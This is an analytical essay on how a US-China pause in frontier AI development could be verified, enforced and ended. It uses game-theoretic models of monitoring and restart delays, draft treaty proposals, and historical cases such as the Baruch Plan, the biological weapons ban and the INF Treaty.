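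Monitoring can change this because a government that catches its rival cheating in time can restart, leaving the rival with 1.0 from a race instead of 3.2 from an unanswered breakout. If monitoring produces an average of m findings a month against a cheat, and the response window is w months, the chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating is no better than keeping the pause, which yields 2.5, if this chance is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. The deterrence condition is therefore that mw is at least 0.383.

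With a 12-month window, 0.032 findings a month would be enough. Catching a cheat would then take 31 months on average, so a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A leader might reasonably want better odds, but cutting the follower's chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either government would pay for in this example.

The participation condition sets that limit. Monitoring reduces each government's payoff by 27m, and a mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race. Neither will sign if the reduction is larger than that gain, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056.

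Together, the two conditions require a window of at least 0.383/0.056, which comes to 6.89 months before rounding. Gan calls this the critical window. More generally, let C be the payoff from a mutual pause, T from an unanswered breakout and R from a race, and let η be the cost of each unit of monitoring. If these are the same for both governments, both can keep to the pause when

ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R) / η

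If the leader can restart immediately, its window is the time the follower needs to catch up. That time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, after which the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is possible until month 31.8. By then, the follower could not catch up before the example's 36-month pause ends and the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause cannot begin.

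Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so on these numbers it would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or a larger benefit from cooperating. Gan suggests the two countries could raise the benefit by committing to the same safety research and verifying it. In the example, this makes cooperation possible until month 25.5.

Another difference from Gan's main example makes Plan A harder to sustain. Both countries would have raised their capabilities together for years before pausing, so they might be nearly equal by 2035. If they are equal, a country that cheats takes the lead immediately. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, the two countries cannot sustain a pause if a lead of six months' progress at full speed is decisive, but they can sustain one until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months' progress. Near-equality might persuade China to sign, but it would also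 leave both countries less time to respond to a breakout.

### Taking away the ability to restart

Gan does not consider a leader that has given up its ability to restart, for example by destroying its data centres. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use its payoffs and catch-up times.

If the leader gave up its ability to restart, its promise to pause would be perfectly believable, but a follower caught cheating would no longer face a race. The follower would get 3.2 from cheating, whether or not it was caught, and 2.5 from keeping to the pause, so it would cheat however good the monitoring was. The leader would foresee this and expect 0.6 from the agreement, less its share of the monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 from racing, so it would not sign.

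Another punishment could replace restarting. If the leader has a 32% chance of catching the follower in time, the punishment has to inflict a loss of 2.2 on the follower, which is more than two-thirds of what a successful breakout is worth. If the leader is certain to catch it, a loss of 0.7 is enough. Trade sanctions might inflict a loss of 0.7, but 2.2 would probably require something closer to Plan A's threat to destroy the follower's chips. A leader that had already dismantled its own data centres would have less to fear from retaliation in kind. But it would first have to find the secret site, and the follower could still retaliate in other ways.

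Losing the ability to restart matters much less if the follower loses its capability too. If both countries scrapped their chips and closed the factories that make them, a breakout would take years, and the leader might have time to rebuild after detecting one. Because the leader's restart time only has to be short compared with the time the follower needs for a breakout, giving up chips and factories might be safe if both countries did it, even though it would be reckless for one alone.

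A leader can also be between these extremes, able to restart but only after a delay. The follower keeps advancing during that delay, which shortens the response window by the same amount. The agreement can hold only if the delay is no longer than the follower's catch-up time minus 6.89 months, or minus 3.45 months if monitoring costs half as much.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Longest tolerable restart delay (months) | The same if monitoring costs half as much |
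|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.2 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 5.74 | None | 2.3 |

A leader that had only switched off its data centres could restart within days, so the delay would hardly matter until about month 18. One that had deleted its best model and needed three months to retrain it would be safe until about month 7. If it needed four months to convert a building into a new data centre, as xAI did in Memphis, it would be safe only until about month 4. If it had to build a gigawatt site from nothing, the follower would overtake it before the site was finished. These estimates use today's construction times, which may be quite different by 2035.

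The falling limit creates a problem for Schelling's advice to build trust in small steps. Two countries might begin with a pause that either could end in days, then dismantle more as each saw the other comply. But in this example the leader can tolerate less delay in the second year than in the first, so it should shorten its restart time as the pause continues, unless the follower's compute is also shrinking. An agreement to dismantle hardware in stages would therefore need to stop both countries from installing new chips before they had dismantled much.

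The leader must also be willing to restart. In Gan's example it is, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. But if the chance of catastrophe in a race were above about 53% instead of 40%, with everything else the same, the leader would prefer to wait. The follower could work this out and cheat without fear of a restart. Such a leader would lose very little by destroying its data centres, because it would not have used them to respond to cheating.

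This is a difficulty for people who think a race to superintelligence would probably end in disaster. Gan also runs the game with the risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. With those risks, the threat to restart is not believable at first. It becomes believable after about six months, because safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly. Cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

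### What the model leaves out

A slow restart may reassure the follower as well as endanger the leader. Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, so the leader gains nothing by making its breakout slower. In a variation, the follower's window also shrinks as compute grows, and cooperation ends at month 12.4 because the follower runs short of time. A restart delay would help because a leader that wanted to cheat would have to rebuild first. If inspectors could detect the rebuilding as easily as training, a delay of just under a month would keep both windows long enough until about month 15. A much longer delay would make the leader's window too short. On these assumptions, the best arrangement is slightly irreversible, which fits the earlier condition for a rebuild time that suits both sides.

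The model also leaves out preventive attacks, so a frightened follower can advance in secret or refuse to sign but cannot bomb the leader's data centres. If the follower would otherwise attack, a permanent sacrifice by the leader could be worth more than it is in the model.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, according to a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If a third country did catch up, both members would want to be able to restart quickly, and each would have a reason to let the other restart.

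The most important assumption may be that a follower wins something lasting by overtaking a paused leader. Gan points out that this is false if the winner is whoever first builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower passes the leader after a year, but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule with three years of accumulated compute and still finishes first, at month 39.6.

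Gan's equations imply that the follower would finish at about month 48. The leader could therefore restart almost ten months late and still finish first, provided its compute had kept growing. If all that matters is who finishes first, the leader has far more time than the 6.89-month window, enough to delete a model and retrain it. It could not scrap its chips and still win, because it needs them to overtake the follower. The shorter window applies if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for example because the follower could use it to launch a crippling cyberattack.

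### Time limits, expert review and notice to withdraw

A pause also needs rules about when it ends and how a member can leave before then. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties, from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none sets out conditions under which its restrictions would no longer be needed. Their provisions on ending mostly cover members that want to leave early. For an AI agreement, Finke looks for an end condition that reflects whether the danger has passed, that governments can check, and that leaves them enough freedom to be willing to sign.

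A fixed time limit is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer. Developers who expected the agreement to expire could also spend its last months preparing for a race. In Gan's model, installing chips during the pause also serves as preparation for a race.

Governments could instead ask a council of experts to decide when development is safe. The experts might estimate the chance of catastrophe or set technical problems for developers to solve. Finke expects governments to resist letting a council make the final decision, since they might disagree with it about, for example, how to weigh unemployment against rogue AI.

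Technical tests can also mislead. In one case Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the pause could end only after a long period without serious AI accidents, anyone who wanted the restrictions to continue would have a reason to cause one.

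Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. An extension would need every member's consent, so any member that wanted to end the pause could block it.

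A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is fairly short by historical standards. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, only about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

Four months' notice could still be too long if a member were cheating. If the leader had to wait out the notice before resuming, that would amount to a four-month restart delay, which the agreement in Gan's example could withstand only until about month 4. If monitoring cost half as much, it could withstand that delay until about month 16. International law generally allows a state to suspend a treaty over a serious breach, but the two governments might spend months arguing over whether one had occurred. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by listing findings that allow an immediate restart, such as an undeclared data centre above a certain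 size, but this would also make a false or invented finding more dangerous.

Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because withdrawal clauses have caused disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many members still do not recognise its departure, but this did not stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons.

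### Leaving the treaty without the chips

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would last indefinitely and give countries far more to lose by leaving. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that several models public in 2025 had already exceeded. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. These limits would stay until the danger had passed, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. One possible sign that it had passed would be a research field with a long record of solving AI safety problems.

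*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that a member could leave at 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. During that year, the member would have to show that it could not build dangerous AI after leaving. Under Article XV, it would move its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment to places approved by the treaty's Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus.

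Withdrawal would then be useless for resuming the race, which is the intention, but it would also be useless for protection. If the United States left because it suspected a secret Chinese project, it would first have to give up its chips, and China would have a say in where they went. China could also block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, because such inspections also require consensus. Each country could still use its own intelligence services to look for violations.

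The draft relies on force to deal with a serious violation. Members may take "protective actions" against anyone who appears to be building superintelligence, including states that have left the treaty. These actions start with sanctions if there is time, and can extend to cyber sabotage and military strikes. In terms of Gan's game, this is another way to punish a cheat without the leader having to restart. It might work well against a small country, but against China it faces Mazarr's objection that strikes on so many sites would have to be nuclear.

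Members would keep their chips while they stayed in the treaty, so the exit rule is itself only a promise. An American government that decided to build superintelligence could ignore the treaty and use the data centres it already had. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders may have to choose between trusting the agreement despite signs of a covert project and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

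They also considered decommissioning all existing AI chips and the factories that make them. This might stretch the time needed for a breakout to a decade or more, giving other countries much longer to intervene. They chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI, and because they thought a less drastic treaty was more likely to be accepted.

### Permanent prohibition

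According to Finke, Anthony Aguirre has proposed that nobody should ever develop certain levels of AI, which implies an agreement with no provision for ending it. This would make sense if such systems could never be made safe, because no amount of preparation would then justify a restart. It would also spare governments from agreeing on a test of safety. Developers would have no expiry date to prepare for, and a follower would not have to fear what the leader might do after a pause ended.

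The main disadvantage of a treaty without an exit clause is that the ban would continue even if researchers solved the problem it was meant to address. Finke also expects governments with no lawful way out to be more likely to break the agreement. Such a treaty can still end if all its members consent. In rare cases, a member may leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the emergence of an outside country with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify.

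A permanent ban can be easy to reverse in practice. If members keep large data centres running for permitted uses, a government could break the ban within days. A five-year agreement to dismantle chip factories would be harder to reverse, because members would need years to rebuild them. Rivals therefore have to look at the hardware as well as the treaty's duration to judge how soon a member could resume.

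The AI Futures Project includes a much longer halt, called Plan S, among its alternatives. The group's main doubts about it, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, are that the agreement would probably collapse within a few years or decades and that a secret project would have longer to succeed. But in a discussion of the announcement, a member of the team wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

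Dismantling the hardware would make a collapse less dangerous at first, since everybody would have to rebuild before racing. But it would also make hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, the owner of 100,000 secret chips would be competing with countries that had many millions. If those countries had scrapped theirs, the same 100,000 might be the largest collection in the world.

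## The American offer to give up the atomic bomb in 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. This is the closest precedent for an AI leader offering to surrender the capability that puts it in the lead. The follower was the Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb. Both governments said they wanted to rid the world of atomic weapons, but each wanted the other to take the first irreversible step.

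### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. The American position grew out of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, whose State Department committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five consultants who wrote it.

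Acheson's committee doubted that a treaty would work if it only outlawed bombs and relied on inspectors to police national programmes. Most of the steps in producing peaceful atomic energy are also steps towards a bomb, so an inspector at a uranium plant would have to guess what its owner intended. The committee's consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could run safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under licence. Any national plant making bomb material would then break the rules, whatever its owner intended.

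The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government could still seize those on its own soil, but the consultants thought it would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. During that year, other governments could attack with conventional weapons, or take over the plants on their own territory and make bombs too. The plan would therefore have left the major powers with similar rebuild times. The consultants based their one-year estimate partly on a belief that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not technically possible.

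In their first draft, the consultants wrote almost nothing about how the United States would hand over what it had. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes how Acheson's committee made them add a section on stages. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, warned that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted the stages to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants feared that the section would advertise distrust, but they wrote it because someone else would have done so if they had refused.

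In the final version, the Authority would take over raw materials first, then production plants, and weapons research last. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be in a good position if the plan collapsed. They gave no date for ending bomb production. Acheson's committee wrote that the government would have to decide that later, in light of the world situation.

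### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the international Authority and added punishment for atomic violations. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could veto its decisions, and Baruch wanted to remove the veto over these punishments. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized an Authority plant might need 12 months or less to build a bomb, rather than the several years it would take starting from nothing.

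The United States offered to stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how once the controls and punishments were in effective operation. Neither Baruch nor the American memoranda that followed defined "effective".

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought, probably rightly, that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the Security Council's procedures were. But Baruch had told the American public that it was essential to remove the veto over punishing violations, which left him little room to compromise. His demand also gave the Soviet Union an objection that had nothing to do with how the controls would work.

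### The Soviet counterproposal

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first sign a ban on making or using atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Meanwhile, two committees would study the exchange of scientific information and ways to ensure compliance. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that the ban itself made no provision for inspection.

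Each government would punish violators under its own laws. In late July, according to N.Z. Press Association's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, Gromyko said that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The Dutch delegate had already responded to the idea of a bare ban by listing earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoning wells.

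| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | All countries reveal their uranium and let the Authority control it | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Later steps | The Authority takes over dangerous plants, and the United States disposes of its bombs once controls work | Governments try to agree on controls |
| Position if the process stops halfway | The United States still has its bombs and knows more about Soviet uranium | The United States has no bombs, and no inspectors are in the Soviet Union |

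### Two first steps that nobody could take back

Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm. The Soviet Union had no bombs to give up, but it did have secrets. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that it held only two cards, which were that the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. He said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process after the early stages and lose very little.

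The Soviet step was arguably harder to reverse, because the United States could build new bombs, but the Soviet Union could not take back what American officers had learned about the location of its mines and laboratories. That information would have been useful for an attack. During the American monopoly, generals including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet bomb. In 1949 George Eliot, a leading military analyst, proposed bombing Soviet atomic facilities if Moscow did not accept the Baruch Plan. Burdette and Demelash rated this danger higher, that a leader would attack to guard its monopoly.

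American fears were reasonable too. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the talks whom Wu cites, judged that by January 1947 the United States had demobilised so far that it would have been "naked" if the Soviet Union had accepted its plan.

### What the Americans would still have known

American scientists and engineers would have remembered how to build a bomb after the country had given up its last one. Barnard and colleagues found this reassuring, because the United States would have a head start if the agreement failed. Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the facts needed for the UN talks might shorten a five-year foreign bomb programme by as much as a year, but nobody could get the experience of running the plants from a document.

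That head start gave the Soviet Union reason to be suspicious. Under the American plan it would have to stop its programme before it had learned to build a bomb, while the Americans would still have people who had already built one. In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Since the Americans were offering to dispose of their bombs, the charge looks unfair as a claim about stockpiles, but it is more persuasive as a claim that only they could quickly make more.

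Gromyko's ban would not have removed the American head start either. The Soviet Union proposed in 1947 that countries destroy their finished and unfinished bombs, but the delegates could not agree on what "destruction" meant, and the proposal did not specify what should happen to the nuclear fuel inside. The American delegate replied that the fuel was the real danger. A government that took its bombs apart and kept the fuel could presumably reassemble them long before anyone else could make fuel from scratch.

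### What each side did in the meantime

Neither side stopped its weapons programme during the talks. The United States went on making bombs and tested them at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech. Wu suggests that this may have made American pledges harder to believe. In August 1945, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Delay suited the Soviet Union because every month of talks brought it closer to a bomb.

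The Soviet position on inspection shifted. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Moscow that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. The next month Stalin approved a proposal by Molotov for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But the Soviet Union still wanted the bombs destroyed first. It would accept only periodic visits to declared sites, and most of the commission's members thought it had almost ignored hidden sites.

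At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted for it and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The talks continued without much hope until the General Assembly suspended them in November 1949.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The American monopoly had lasted four years, as Bush and a colleague had predicted in 1944. Groves, who had more influence on Truman, usually predicted 20. A leader that expects its lead to last 20 years will demand far more for giving it up than one that expects four. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, but by then the Soviet Union could make them too.

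### Whether the offer was sincere

Zaidi and Dafoe, who reviewed the work of historians, find every sign that the consultants believed in their plan. But most of the historians they cite think Baruch was at best weakly committed to international control and preferred no deal to one with further concessions. One of them, Shane Maddock, raises the possibility that Baruch designed the plan as obvious propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda purposes, and that much the same was true of the Soviet Union.

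Wu puts more weight on misjudgement. American officials worked out what would make the controls effective and gave little thought to what the Soviet Union could accept. They also seem to have expected other countries to trust American pledges.

The Soviet Union could not have told from the proposal whether the United States meant to disarm. A government that never meant to do so could have offered the same terms, because the United States would keep its bombs until the end of the process and have a large say in deciding when that point had been reached. This is the problem Patell and Guest describe, in which an aggressive government copies a peaceful one.

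### Whether another order could have worked

The foreign-policy writer James Chace is the most hopeful, arguing in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996) that there might have been no Cold War if Acheson's effort had succeeded. Joseph Lieberman, another historian of the talks, speculated that the Soviet Union might have admitted foreign inspectors if the United States had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu notes that nobody can prove or disprove this.

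Gromyko wrote about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe also think the talks had more than enough reasons to fail. Any monitoring good enough to reassure the Americans would probably have looked to Stalin like a threat to his survival. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for example if Stalin had died in 1945 or if the two countries had been equally strong.

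The pessimists have the better case, mainly because Stalin had ordered a bomb before anyone made him an offer. But their case is strongest when applied to Stalin, and it does not show that two governments that both wanted a deal could never have found a workable order for its steps.

Such governments would still have had trouble with the last stage. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had 12 bombs and disposed of one each time the Soviet Union opened another twelfth of its territory to inspectors. Each exchange would look small and fair, but after 11 of them the United States would still have a monopoly, with one bomb, and the Soviet Union would have revealed most of its secrets. The Americans would then have to give up their last bomb, and with it the monopoly, without knowing whether the last unopened region contained a bomb factory.

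Schelling's small steps work because a party that cheats loses the benefits of the steps still to come, but at the last step no such benefits remain. Both sides can see this from the start, so a Soviet government that expected the Americans to keep the twelfth bomb would have had less reason to open the first region.

Somebody also has to decide when each stage is complete. The commission's majority wanted the commission to decide, but the United States had just won a vote there by ten to none, and Skobel'tsyn expected the United States to control any international authority in practice. A Soviet veto over each stage would have created a similar problem for the United States, because the Soviet Union could then have refused to certify any stage that worked against Soviet interests.

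In December 1945 the State Department had considered a looser sequence, in which a new stage could begin before the previous one was finished. Overlapping stages might have let both sides take risks at the same time, but they would not have made the last bomb easier to give up. The consultants' idea of spreading plants among countries came closer to solving that problem, because the United States would have known that it could make bombs again about as fast as anyone else. But it would have had to trust that the Soviet Union had no secret plant, and the Soviet Union would have had to believe that American experience gave a lead of only a few months. When the two countries cut their arsenals decades later, both kept enough warheads to avoid the problem of giving up the last one.

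## The bans on biological weapons and intermediate-range missiles

The United States has given up a class of weapon more than once. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union abolished both countries' land-based intermediate-range missiles. Moscow cheated both times. The United States never went back to biological weapons, but it left the missile treaty in 2019 and tested a new missile 16 days later. In both cases it had other weapons that could serve many of the same purposes.

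### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up all methods of biological warfare and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines and safety measures. Three months later he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He asked for nothing in return. The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the arms control scholar Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress. Part of Fort Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the programme, became a cancer laboratory, and army scientists stayed in another part to work on vaccines and treatments.

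Because the United States kept its defensive research, it could have started making biological weapons again fairly quickly. Its scientists still handled dangerous germs and understood how to spread them. In 1999 and 2000, a small Pentagon team tested how easily terrorists could make anthrax by building a plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment. The team used it to produce a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium. Building a full arsenal would have taken longer because the army would also have had to test bombs and sprayers.

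### The convention and the secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union opposed Britain's proposed treaty against biological weapons until 1971. When American and Soviet negotiators settled the final text, they removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

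At the end of 1971, while the negotiators were finishing, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme, which dated from 1928, to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier, hardier and more resistant to drugs. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, some run by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents, and seven or eight plants could have begun making thousands of tons of them within a year of an order. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, includes smallpox, plague and Marburg virus among the diseases the programme turned into weapons.

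Without a right to inspect, the United States could not settle its suspicions about Soviet biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Washington could not prove otherwise. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins to communist forces in South-East Asia, an accusation that was probably wrong.

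The proof came from the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory, who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued until that March and promised to end it, but he left the officials who had run it in their posts. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British experts into its military laboratories, but it then obstructed talks on the visits until the talks ended in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has again denied that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

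### Whether Moscow believed Nixon

Few people in the Soviet programme seem to have believed Nixon when he renounced biological weapons. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy chief, recalls that he and his colleagues thought the renunciation was a hoax. Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had heard at KGB briefings that the Americans were still developing such weapons.

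The United States had destroyed its stocks in front of American and foreign journalists, and in August 1972 it gave a Soviet delegation a tour of some of its former weapons buildings. The Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials who wanted to keep doubting could say that the work had moved to universities and private companies. An AI leader that deleted a model would face similar doubts about whether it had kept hidden copies.

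An American deception operation made matters worse. Since 1965 the FBI and the army had been feeding Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that a secret American programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

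Historians have not settled how much harm this did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, thought the deception might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention, judging from his interviews with former officials and scientists. Both could be true if the false reports influenced which germs the Soviet Union made but not whether it made them. The Central Committee documents Leitenberg obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, too late to show what Soviet leaders believed in 1971.

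Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, and that other motives are enough to explain the Soviet expansion. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, wanted money to rebuild Soviet genetics after decades in which Stalin and Khrushchev had backed a crank theory of heredity. He had learned that the party would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, had to justify them to colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made them pointless.

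Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may have strengthened those sceptics. If so, it briefly made the Soviet programme more likely to close, before Ovchinnikov and Smirnov won the argument. The renunciation is also hard to blame for what followed. A 1967 Soviet decree had already called for preparations to match the American programme, so Smirnov would have had an even stronger case if the United States had kept its weapons.

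### Why the United States did not rebuild

Nixon's government saw little military use for biological weapons because they act slowly and a change in the wind can carry them to the wrong people. The United States could also retaliate with nuclear weapons or with the chemical weapons it kept at the time, having promised only not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that if anybody used germs against the United States, it would answer with nuclear weapons.

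These reasons still applied when the Soviet cheating came to light. Vaccines and masks might have protected people from a Soviet anthrax bomb, but an American anthrax bomb would not have. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union planned to deliver its germs from medium bombers, which could not reach the United States beyond Alaska. Europe and China were in more danger. By the time Washington had proof, the Soviet Union was close to collapse, and American and European money later helped convert many of the weapons facilities to civilian work. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), which compares six arms control agreements, likewise finds that the United States had little incentive to reverse its decision because it had no interest in a large biological arsenal.

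The United States also managed without biological weapons when a third country, Iraq, acquired them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin. The United States vaccinated about 150,000 of its troops against anthrax and warned Iraq of severe retaliation. Iraq did not use the weapons, though historians disagree about whether the warning was the reason.

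### The missile treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could hit most of NATO's European members but not the United States. NATO decided in 1979 to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe and to offer talks at the same time. The United States built the missiles partly to have something to trade, because NATO's members doubted that Moscow would give up the SS-20 unless it faced a similar threat. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles. Moscow refused, and it walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in 1983, but it accepted much the same terms in 1987.

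The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. It gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to destroy their existing missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Inspectors could visit missile bases, storage sites and repair sites, sometimes at short notice, and each country kept inspectors permanently stationed outside one of the other's assembly plants. The inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last missile was destroyed, but the ban had no end date.

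Both countries kept substitutes for the banned missiles. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Before destroying a missile, each side could remove its warhead and guidance system and use them in other weapons. Reagan's defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told the Senate that either country could also aim its long-range missiles at the same targets.

The treaty reassured Soviet leaders because it eliminated an especially frightening weapon, even though Washington could still destroy any city in the Soviet Union and Moscow any city in Western Europe. The American Pershing II could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union about ten minutes after launch, compared with about half an hour for a missile fired from the United States. Soviet leaders feared that it would give them no time to react to a surprise attack. By giving it up, the United States removed that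 fear while keeping slower weapons for retaliation. Substitutes make a capability easier to give up, but giving it up will not calm a rival if the substitutes are just as alarming.

### Russia's forbidden missile

Russia probably began secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a press briefing, explains how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range.

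American intelligence noticed suspicious tests in 2008 but at first could not tell that the missile was meant to be launched from land. By late 2011 the Obama administration had concluded that Russia was breaking the treaty. It raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia began deploying the missile in December 2016.

The inspections had ended before this. They might have missed the missile anyway, because inspectors could only visit sites that the treaty designated. Russia denied the charge and in January 2019 offered to display the missile if the United States would demonstrate that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused, because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it, and demanded that Russia destroy the missile.

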